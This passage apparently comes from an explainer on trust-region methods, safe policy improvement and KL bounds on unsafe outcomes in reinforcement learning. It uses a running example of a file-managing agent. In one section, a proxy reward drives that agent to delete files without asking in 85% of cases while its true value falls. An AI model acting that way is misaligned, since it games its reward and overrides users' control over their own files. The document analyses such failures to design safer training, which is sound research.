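The proof uses a technique called coupling, in which both policies run on the same random numbers. If the policies are within a total variation distance of α in every state, they can be coupled so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. After t steps, they have made identical choices with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ. In that case they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. The states differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.

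Even in an unfamiliar state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε in absolute value, because the old policy's choices have an average advantage of zero and the new policy departs from them with probability at most α. The error at step t is therefore at most 4εα(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ), and summing the discounted errors gives the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of α because an error requires the policies to disagree twice, first on the way to an unfamiliar state and then in that state. In the disk example, the two disagreements are the skipped backup and the quick deletion.

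The same argument gives a penalty of 44α² for the disk example, which has two steps, no discounting and a maximum absolute advantage of 11.

| α | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.070 | −0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.080 | −0.240 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | −2.000 | −10.000 |

An agent that maximises the guaranteed gain cannot lower its return. Let M(π′) be the surrogate minus the penalty. M never exceeds the true return, and it equals the true return at the current policy, where the penalty is zero. The current policy is always one of the options, so the best option has an M at least as high. Therefore:

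J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π_old) = J(π_old)

In the disk example, M is highest at α = 0.023. It guarantees a gain of 0.023 there, and the actual gain is 0.039.

For simplicity, Schulman and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent knows every advantage exactly. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) restores a guarantee for estimated advantages. It raises the penalty in each state according to the largest estimation error there, so an agent with poor estimates must take smaller steps.

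### What TRPO and PPO give up

The literal bound permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is:

4 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.01² / 0.01² = 3.96

At that distance, the surrogate can rise by at most 2αε/(1 − γ) = 2, which is less than the penalty, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement from even the best possible update. Half of the penalty comes from a simplification in the last line of the proof, but the sharper expression still gives a penalty of 1.99, almost as large as the maximum rise. Under the simpler formula, α has to be below about 0.005 for the bound to guarantee any improvement, and that is enough only if every state offers the largest possible advantage. If the available gain is a twentieth of the maximum, α has to be below 0.00025.

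TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate under a constraint on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Schulman and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 nats in all their experiments. If the KL divergence were the same in every state, this limit would allow a total variation distance of about 0.07. At that distance, the theoretical penalty is 198 and the largest possible surrogate gain is 14.

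The average also hides large changes in rare states. A state that accounts for 1% of visits can change by a full nat while the average stays at 0.01. Achiam worked out what the average constraint still guarantees, which is a limit on the loss from one update:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the KL limit, and ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the guarantee is that the return can fall by at most 1,400. The performance-difference identity already limits the fall to ε/(1 − γ) = 100, so the guarantee adds nothing at this setting. With the same γ, it gives a tighter limit only when δ is below about 0.00005.

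Even so, TRPO solved every task in tests on simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk. A closely related method, which used a fixed penalty coefficient instead of the constraint, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even with its best step size. The researchers could test a limit on the maximum KL divergence only on a simple pole-balancing task, where the agent learned somewhat more slowly than with a limit on the average. These results support using the constraint to choose step sizes, but they do not restore the lost guarantee.

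PPO, which Schulman and other colleagues proposed in 2017, removes the constraint too. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio ρ = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) and maximises the average of:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

With a clip width c of 0.2 and an old action probability of 0.30, raising the probability above 0.36 doesn't further improve the objective if the action's advantage is positive, and lowering it below 0.24 doesn't if the advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, moving it back still improves the objective.

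Clipping removes an incentive to move the policy further but does not stop it from moving. A single gradient step can overshoot the clipping range, and training on one action changes the network's behaviour elsewhere. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the total variation distance in a state is half the average of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions. PPO checks |ρ − 1| for one sampled action at a time, which is a very noisy test of the distance. PPO therefore has neither a constraint on the whole policy nor a lower bound on the return.

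### Small steps can travel any distance

Because the trust region moves with the agent, even the exact guarantee does not limit total drift. The file-managing agent initially deletes files without asking in 1% of cases. Suppose the proxy reward gives it 1 point for each such deletion, because it saves time, and nothing for asking. The designers also care about losing wanted files, which subtracts an average of 3 points per deletion, so the true reward for deleting without asking is −2 on average.

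Each update maximizes the proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence from the previous policy to at most 0.01 nats, the limit used for TRPO.

| Updates | Deletes without asking | Proxy reward | True reward | Reverse KL from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.21 | −0.41 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.54 | −1.08 | 1.80 |
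| 15 | 85% | 0.85 | −1.70 | 3.51 |

The agent makes only one decision, so no later states can introduce error and the surrogate is exact. Each update raises the return on the given reward, as guaranteed, but makes the true result worse. The KL divergences of the individual steps also add up to much less than the divergence between the first and last policies. Fifteen steps of 0.01 nats sum to 0.15 nats, but the policy ends 3.5 nats from where it began, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

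If the penalty were toward the original policy instead, with β = 0.5, the closed form for KL-penalised training would put the optimum at about 7% of cases, and more updates would not push the agent past it. Some methods combine the old policy and the reference in one penalty. Others add a limit on a separately measured safety cost, which an ordinary trust region lacks.

### Trust regions for language models

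The original bound breaks down for language models because developers usually apply no discounting, so γ = 1 and the penalty is infinite. In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) calculate that the theory allows a trust region with a radius of (1 − γ)/(8γ), which is about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, where no update is allowed. They recommend keeping the structure of a trust region and treating its radius as a setting to tune. They also derive a clipping rule that produces exactly the same update as a sample-based form of TRPO with total variation. Under that rule, all the actions sampled in one state share one limit, so a large change to one leaves less room for the others, whereas PPO and GRPO give each token its own limit.

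Qi and colleagues derive a finite bound for answers of at most T tokens. If ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and α is the largest total variation distance at any token, the penalty is:

2ξT(T − 1)α²

Long answers now loosen the bound, as a high discount factor did before. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a bound of this form to answers of 4,096 tokens. With a maximum KL divergence of only 0.0001 nats per token and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound allows an error of up to 1,677. The paper's own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with further assumptions about total variation.

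This guarantee covers an update only if its predicted gain exceeds 4.1, over four times the highest possible reward, although the paper calls the guarantee non-vacuous. The 4.1 figure assumes, among other things, a total variation distance of 0.05 between the two policies' complete answers, which alone limits any change in average reward, up or down, to 0.05.

Li and colleagues also prove that no limit on the average KL divergence can control the maximum, which all their bounds depend on. Their method, trust region masking, therefore discards a whole answer from the training batch if any token in it exceeds the KL limit. The guarantee still requires every context the model could reach to respect the limit, including those that were never sampled. The method discards nothing when this condition holds, so the bound does not apply to any update where it discards an answer. The share of answers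 that pass is useful mainly as a warning sign, and the paper recommends keeping it above 70%.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, masking kept training stable, while PPO clipping made instability worse. These results support using masking to stabilise training, but they do not test the guarantee, because the limit on the maximum divergence was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the theoretical example.

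Part of the instability comes from small numerical differences between programs rather than from learning. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can give a token different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, a token can have a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other.

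Qi and colleagues found that the stability of training depended on which program computed the anchor's probabilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should have reached nearly 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, training collapsed even at a very low learning rate. It also collapsed when they measured the trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training program, but remained stable when they used the probabilities under which the model had written the answers.

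At most 0.5% of all updates caused the collapse. Each of these updates cut the probability of a token in a poorly scored answer by 0.5 or more, and blocking them was enough to prevent the collapse. Blocking only cuts of 0.8 or more did not prevent it.

PPO's ratio test is badly suited to limiting how much probability an update moves. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within a clip width of 0.2, although 19% of the probability has moved. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% has moved. Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), introduced by Qi and colleagues, replaces the ratio test with a limit on the divergence itself. Its simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five larger experiments on mathematics.

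It also reached higher scores from a learned reward model in two RLHF experiments. One of the trained models won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, which is some evidence that its higher score wasn't just due to reward hacking.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the improvement bound from total variation to a broad class of divergences, including KL and chi-squared. The paper tests four divergences, each with three ways of estimating it from a sampled token. PPO's clipping corresponds to total variation with the crudest estimate. In the best combination, the clipping rule multiplies the token's contribution to the KL divergence by its old probability, so changes to rare tokens count for less. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics and four programming tests.

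| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (PPO's clipping) | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL, weighted by old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

The gains are large, but the comparison changes both the kind of limit and its strength. Cai and colleagues kept the same numerical threshold when they added the weighting. Because a probability is never above 1, the weighted rule allows every change that the unweighted rule does, and many more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a looser limit. The advantage over other methods was also less uniform than the paper claims. In mathematics, chi-squared divergence with DPPO's style of estimate scored 34.8, slightly below GMPO, a method that clips whole answers, which scored 35.1.

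These revisions make training faster and more stable, but they also let rare behaviour become common sooner. If PPO's clipping worked as a hard limit of 20% per update, a token with a probability of 0.0001 would need 38 updates to reach 0.1. A limit of 0.2 on the absolute change in probability would allow the same increase in one update.

Developers often compress a model before deployment, so the policy people use may also differ from the one that was trained. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of an agent trained with reinforcement learning, and its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, nearly collapsed. They extended the TRPO bound to such altered policies. Under the extended bound, an update improves most of them with a chosen probability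 if the guaranteed average improvement is large compared with how much the improvement varies across alterations.

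## How does safe policy improvement avoid doing worse than the baseline?

Safe policy improvement changes a baseline policy only where the data contain enough examples to judge the change, and keeps the baseline's behaviour everywhere else. The best-known method, SPIBB, comes with a proof that the new policy will probably earn at least as much reward as the baseline, minus a small tolerance. Keeping that tolerance small requires millions of examples of an action in a given state before the method may change that action's probability there. Researchers usually set this threshold between 3 and 1,000 examples, and at those settings the evidence for the method's safety comes from experiments.

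### Learning from records alone

TRPO and PPO collect new data after every update, so a mistake in one update can show up in the next batch. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset of past steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples, because years may pass before anyone can measure the result of a decision, and a bad policy could stay in use all that time.

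The simplest approach is to build a model of the environment from the dataset and find the policy that gets the most reward in it. The model uses the average recorded reward for each action and treats the frequency of each outcome as its probability. If the dataset contains two attempts at an action and both went well, the model predicts that the action always goes well.

A trust region does not solve this problem. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that if the region moves with the agent, the agent ends up with the same policy as if it had optimised the model with no anchor. A region fixed around the baseline is too conservative, because it restricts actions that appear often in the data as tightly as rare ones.

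Safe policy improvement (SPI) starts from a requirement on the result:

P(J(π_new) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π_b is the baseline policy, ζ is the largest drop in return that the developers will tolerate, and δ is the highest probability of a larger drop that they will accept. If the baseline's return is 0.4, with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the new policy's return must be at least 0.3 with a probability of at least 95%. "Safe" therefore refers only to the return, and a policy that does slightly worse than the baseline can still count as safe.

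An exact copy of the baseline always meets the requirement, so a useful method must also find improvements. In one older approach, developers train a candidate policy on part of the data, use the rest to compute a lower bound on its return, and deploy it only if the bound is high enough. Laroche and colleagues note that these estimates vary widely and that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in a task. SPIBB instead restricts which policies the agent may consider.

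### SPIBB step by step

1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action appears in the records.
2. Mark every pair that appears fewer than N times.
3. Give each marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Estimate the values again under the new policy, using the model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

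Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant, which may lower the probability of a marked action but may not raise it.

Suppose the file-managing agent finds a disk almost full. It can compress old files, ask the user which files to remove, move files to an archive or delete files without asking. The threshold N is 10. The values below are invented, and the estimates for the two well-recorded actions are exact. By chance, both recorded deletions removed files nobody needed, and all three recorded questions went to users who were away.

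| | Baseline | Records | Estimated value | True value | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | No anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 0.4 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Delete without asking | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | −5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average estimated value | 2.2 | | | | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Average true value | 2.7 | | | | 3.1 | 2.2 | −5.0 |

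Strict SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities of 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for deleting, then gives the remaining 0.6 to archiving, which has a higher estimated value than compressing. The relaxed variant assigns probability to actions in order of estimated value, starting with the highest. Deleting has the highest estimated value but is capped at 0.1, so archiving, which has no cap, gets the other 0.9.

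Strict SPIBB gains 0.4 points both in the model and in reality. It leaves the probabilities of asking and deleting unchanged, so any errors in their estimates cancel out when the old and new policies are compared. The model predicts a gain of 1.0 for the relaxed variant, but in reality it loses 0.5, because it stops asking users based on three records that turned out badly by chance. This is why the proof covers only the strict variant. Strict SPIBB also keeps deleting without asking in 10% of cases, because it preserves the baseline's faults wherever there are few records.

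In this example, the baseline would have asked the user about 28 times in 95 visits, but the data contain only three such cases, so another policy must have produced many of the records. SPIBB's steps work the same way on such data, but its theorem does not apply.

### What the theorem promises, and at what price

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues states that strict SPIBB meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ when the tolerated loss is:

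ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (Ĵ(π_new) − Ĵ(π_b))

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible return in absolute terms, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The last bracket is the gain that the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose.

The proof treats every stretch in which the agent copies the baseline as one long action. Each of the agent's remaining choices then has at least N records in the data, so the error in its estimated outcome probabilities is at most ε, the square root in the formula. The factor 2^|S| accounts for errors in the estimated probability of every possible set of next states. An error of size ε can change the estimated return of an allowed policy by up to 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The estimates for the new policy and the baseline can each be off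 by that much, which gives the factor of 4.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a baseline whose probabilities the developers know. It also assumes that the baseline collected the data, because the records must show the long actions as the baseline performs them.

An earlier result, from a 2016 paper by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, gives the number of records at which developers could safely optimise the model with no anchor. Every pair must appear at least this often:

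N = 8V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)

For 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a maximum return of 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to:

8/(0.1² × 0.05²) × ln(2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵/0.05) = 320,000 × 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million

With 100 pairs, the dataset would need at least 820 million steps, and far more if the baseline rarely takes some actions. SPIBB does not require every pair to reach the count. But its theorem has a larger constant, so the threshold N would have to be about 33 million to guarantee ζ = 0.1 when the model predicts no gain. A tighter formula reduces this to about 13 million. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes this formula as the best known.

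Laroche and colleagues used thresholds N near 10. At N = 10 and the values above, Theorem 2 gives a tolerated loss of 181 minus the predicted gain. If returns lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so at this setting the theorem does not limit the loss any further. Without a predicted gain, the tolerated loss falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 328,000. Developers therefore must choose N by experiment, just as they choose the KL limit in TRPO.

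### How SPIBB performed in experiments

The first test used a 5 × 5 grid with the same numbers of states and actions as the calculation above. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1 point on reaching the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline earns 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 runs, with datasets of 10 to 10,000 journeys. In each run they collected data, trained a policy and measured its true return. They reported the average return and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

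| Method | Treatment of rarely recorded actions | Average return | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | Trusts the estimates | Above the baseline, far from the best possible | Below the baseline, at times even with very large datasets |
| Robust MDP | Plans for the worst plausible outcome | Lower than with no anchor | Too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP | Subtracts a penalty from their reward | Among the best, at one setting | Below the baseline on small datasets |
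| Strict SPIBB | Copies the baseline | Slightly behind the best | Above the baseline, with slight exceptions on the smallest datasets |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Never raises their probability | Among the best | Above the baseline |

More data did not reliably keep the unanchored agent from doing worse than the baseline. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome can make such an action look better than it is.

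Caution alone did not protect the agent either. Under the robust method, the agent learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, and never went to the goal. RaMDP did the same when its penalty was 0.004 or more, behaved almost like an agent with no anchor at 0.002 or less, and worked well only at 0.003. SPIBB falls back on a policy that already reaches the goal, so setting its threshold too high mainly limits how much it improves on that policy.

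The relaxed variant was safer than the strict one here, although it has no proof. This is probably because a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that appears rarely in its records is often a poor one, and dropping it on little evidence is usually right. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the strict variant did slightly better. With that data, both variants fell below the baseline in the worst runs when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 journeys.

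The researchers next generated random environments and baselines at nine levels of quality between a random policy and the best one. With a weak baseline, a tenth of the way up, the agent with no anchor and RaMDP did best on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. With a strong baseline, nine tenths of the way up, relaxed SPIBB had the highest average, and only the two SPIBB variants counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. The researchers allow a small loss here, describing a score of −0.5 as still good. That score means falling below the baseline by half the distance between it and the best policy, which for a baseline this strong is 5% of the distance between a random policy and the best one.

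Counting works only when states repeat. For a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a **pseudo-count**, which adds up the similarity between the current state and each recorded state where the same action was taken. They applied SPIBB's rule to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The theorem does not cover this version, called SPIBB-DQN.

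In 300 runs at each setting, the ordinary DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs earned −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at every threshold of 1 or higher, and it also did so in its worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or higher. Its advantage was smaller without random noise in the helicopter's movement, because the baseline flew better and there was less room for improvement.

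### Getting more from the same records

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB treats nine records of an action like none and ten like a million. Nadjahi and colleagues replace the threshold with an error budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives each action an error e(s, a) that shrinks with the square root of its number of records, and requires in every state:

Σₐ e(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget ε when the action has fewer records. In the disk example, suppose the error is 1/√n for an action with n records. Moving all of compression's probability, 0.4, to archiving then takes 0.4 × (0.14 + 0.16) = 0.12 from the budget. The same amount would allow a shift of only 0.14 from compression to deletion.

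With a budget of 0.12, the policy with the highest value in the model makes the second change, because the model predicts a gain of 0.42 points from that change and 0.40 from the first. This raises deletion without asking from 10% to 24% of cases and lowers the true value by about 1 point. Neither version of SPIBB would allow the increase in deletions, but Soft-SPIBB does and relies on the budget to limit the damage.

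Nadjahi and colleagues limit how far the new policy can fall below the baseline, provided the model predicts that no change lowers the expected return when the agent follows the baseline afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from any state is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ). A second theorem covers policies without that restriction, but it also assumes that actions with plenty of data do not lead mainly to actions with little.

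These limits are loose too. The researchers showed results in their random environments for a budget of 2. With γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1, the first theorem would allow a loss of up to 40 at that budget. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 in the earlier example with 25 states would require a budget of 0.005, which would let the agent move only 0.2% of its probability between two actions with ten records each.

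In the experiments, a fast approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs with a strong baseline. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it fell slightly below the baseline, but only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 journeys. It also beat SPIBB-DQN on the helicopter task and was less sensitive to its settings. A version that changed the policy only once, and so met the conditions of the first theorem, was no safer in practice and improved less on large datasets.

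Engelen and colleagues increase the counts with a method called parametric SPIBB, which adds together the records of all state-action pairs that developers know have the same probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. A separate step, which needs no data, removes any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently.

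Tests of the method covered five tasks, with 1,024 runs per task. Pooling counts reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid task and in a version of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. On Taxi, a standard task in which the agent carries passengers around a grid, combining pooling with action removal worked better than either alone.

Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one unlucky estimate now affects every pair that shares it. In three of the five tasks, the worst runs fell below the baseline, by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this problem in rock-paper-scissors and kept most of the savings in data. All the losses stayed within the tolerated loss ζ, but this is weak evidence of safety because ζ was about 2,895 points in Taxi.

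### Beating the baseline and avoiding unsafe states

An agent can earn a higher return than the baseline and still enter dangerous states more often, if the extra reward outweighs the recorded penalty for entering them. The baseline itself may also be dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a **shield**, a filter that removes risky actions before SPIBB optimises over the rest.

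The method builds the shield from the same dataset. For each possible transition, it computes a range that should contain the true probability. If each range is allowed a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, it extends 0.70 on either side of the estimate with ten records and 0.07 with 1,000. The method then calculates how likely the agent is, after each action, to reach a target state without entering an unsafe one, assuming the least favourable probabilities in those ranges and the safest possible later choices. It blocks every action for which this probability is 1 − θ or lower. The risk limit θ was 0.2 in three experiments and 0.01 in the fourth.

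SPIBB copies the baseline, so the baseline has to obey the shield too. The method removes the blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. If the shield in the disk example blocked the agent from deleting files without asking the user, strict SPIBB would ask in 33% of cases and archive files in the other 67%. The true value would rise from 3.1 to 4.0.

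Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action the shield allows leaves a way to stay within the risk limit θ. This does not limit the total risk to θ, because the risk of each action is calculated without counting risks the agent has already taken, and as if its later choices will be safe. With θ = 0.2, an agent could take a 19% risk of disaster at each of five steps, if a safe option existed each time. It would then end in disaster 65% of the time without breaking the shield's rule. The proof also requires developers to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and it assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit.

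Across 1,000 trials on each of four tasks, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7, shielded SPIBB did better than ordinary SPIBB on small datasets, and the two became similar as data increased. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

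These comparisons favour the shield to some extent. Three of the baselines chose half their actions at random, and the fourth chose 95% at random, so the shield had many obvious faults to remove, more than a careful baseline would have. The shield also used knowledge of unsafe states and possible transitions that ordinary SPIBB did not have.

A policy can also do harm that a single return does not measure. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that wants text messages to keep more of its users without a large rise in the cost of sending them. It extends the SPI requirement to several such "guardrail" outcomes, so that the chance of any one of them falling too far below the baseline is at most α. The method covers only single decisions, such as whether to send a message, that do not affect later situations.

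### Penalties in deep offline learning

A neural network's input states usually don't repeat exactly, and most deep offline methods do not use counts. They instead penalise distance from the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. If the penalty is a KL divergence with coefficient β, the best policy has the same closed form as in RLHF, with each action's estimated advantage in place of the reward.

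Such a penalty holds the agent closer to the baseline everywhere, but it is equally strong whether a value was estimated from two records or 40. In the disk example, β = 2 would raise the rate of deletion without asking from 10% to 33%, whereas SPIBB would keep it at 10%.

For agents that output one exact action, such as the force on each joint of a robot, a common method is TD3+BC. The policy μ learns to maximise:

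α Q(s, μ(s)) − ‖μ(s) − a‖²/n

Here a is the recorded action, n is the number of components in an action, and Q is a learned estimate of value, scaled to a standard size. A larger α weakens the anchor. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that this penalty pulls the policy toward the average recorded action in each state. The average can be a poor anchor. If half the drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average action would be to drive into it.

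Choi and colleagues varied the strength of the anchor on nine simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A random policy scores about 0 on this benchmark and an expert about 100.

| Anchor | Average score | Task settings with a score below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger (α up to 3) | 66.6 | 0% |
| Weaker (α above 3, up to 20) | 41.9 | 28% |
| Weakest (α above 20, up to 80) | 19.3 | 67% |

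The best single setting was α = 3. A much stronger anchor, at α = 0.2, still scored 62.6, so on these tasks too weak an anchor lowered scores far more than too strong a one.

The researchers also trained chains of four policies, anchoring the first to the recorded actions and each later policy to the one before it. In the middle range of the table, these chains scored 79.9 on average, compared with 41.9 for a single policy. The moving anchor may not explain the gain, because anchoring all the later policies to the first one instead improved results on some tasks, worsened them on others, and hardly changed the average.

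## How much can a bound on divergence limit the chance of an unsafe outcome?

A limit on total KL divergence caps the probability of every event, but for rare disasters the cap is high. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes, a policy within 1 nat of it can cause one in nearly 10% of episodes. Constrained methods give developers more direct control by limiting the time an agent spends in specified unsafe states. But they require more knowledge than a plain anchor, and in experiments they met their limits only approximately.

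### From a KL budget to a probability

Suppose the file-managing agent wipes a user's disk in a share p of episodes under the reference policy and in a share q after training. Sorting all possible episodes by whether the disk survives splits the KL divergence between the two policies into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = kl(q, p) + q × KL(wiped) + (1 − q) × KL(intact)

The first part is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

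kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The other two parts compare how the policies spread probability among episodes with the same outcome. Neither can be negative, so a KL budget of B nats implies that kl(q, p) ≤ B.

When q is above p, kl(q, p) rises with q, so the highest possible q is the one at which kl(q, p) equals B, or 1 if B is at least ln(1/p). *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find the worst transition probability within a given KL distance of a model of the environment.

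| Chance under the reference (p) | B = 0.1 nats | B = 1 | B = 5 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 52% |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These caps are the tightest possible without further assumptions. A policy reaches them if it multiplies the probability of every disk-wiping episode by the same factor and scales down the probabilities of all other episodes by a second factor, which makes the last two parts of the sum zero.

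The caps are high because the rarity of the event enters only through a logarithm. A simpler and slightly looser form of the bound shows this:

q ≤ (B + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

With a KL budget of 1 nat, reducing the disaster's probability under the reference policy from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the cap on the agent's chance of causing it only from 9.5% to 5.9%. A budget in chi-squared divergence would cap rare events far more tightly. Capping a one-in-a-million disaster at one in a thousand would require a KL budget of about 0.006 nats, which would let the agent raise a harmless action from 50% of cases to only about 55%.

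Developers also have to know p. If they watch the reference for 3,000 episodes and never see a wiped disk, they can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%. If p is 0.1%, q can be as high as 22% under a budget of 1 nat. To establish that p is below one in a million, they would need about three million episodes without a wiped disk.

A KL penalty can limit unsafe outcomes more tightly than the table suggests, because the table covers the worst policy within the budget and training may not produce that policy. If all rewards lie within a range R, the closed form for the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability under the reference policy by at most exp(R/β). With R = 4 and β = 1 the factor is 55, so an answer that had a one-in-a-million chance stays rarer than one in 18,000. At β = 0.5 the factor is 2,981, and the limit rises to about one in 335. This bound holds only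 for the exact optimum, and there is no bound if the reward has no upper limit.

### Why the zero row rarely applies

If p is exactly zero, kl(q, p) is infinite for every q above zero, so any finite bound on the divergence rules the event out. Neural policies rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which is always positive, so even a token that scores 20 points below the only likely alternative has a probability of about two in a billion. Policies for simulated robots usually draw each action from a bell-shaped distribution that covers every possible value.

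Reducing the probability of an unsafe action to exactly zero generally requires a hard rule, such as software that blocks a command or the shield used in safe policy improvement. Even then, only the blocked action has zero probability, and the agent may be able to wipe the disk some other way.

### Small differences over many steps

Suppose two policies differ by a total variation distance of 1% at every step. By the coupling argument behind the TRPO bound, they can make the same choice at each step with a probability of at most 99%. The chance that they are still together after 1,000 steps is:

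0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

They part ways with a probability of 99.996%, and the chance is already even after 69 steps.

The effect of a 1% difference between the policies depends on which actions it affects. If one policy picks the left of two equivalent folders 50% of the time and the other picks it 51% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats per step, or 0.2 nats over 1,000 steps. The probability of any event over those steps then differs by at most 32 percentage points between the two policies. If instead the reference wipes the disk once in a million steps and the trained agent does so in 1% of steps, the divergence is 0.08 nats per step, or 82 nats in total. Over 1,000 steps, the reference wipes the disk in 0.1% of episodes and the agent does so in nearly all of them.

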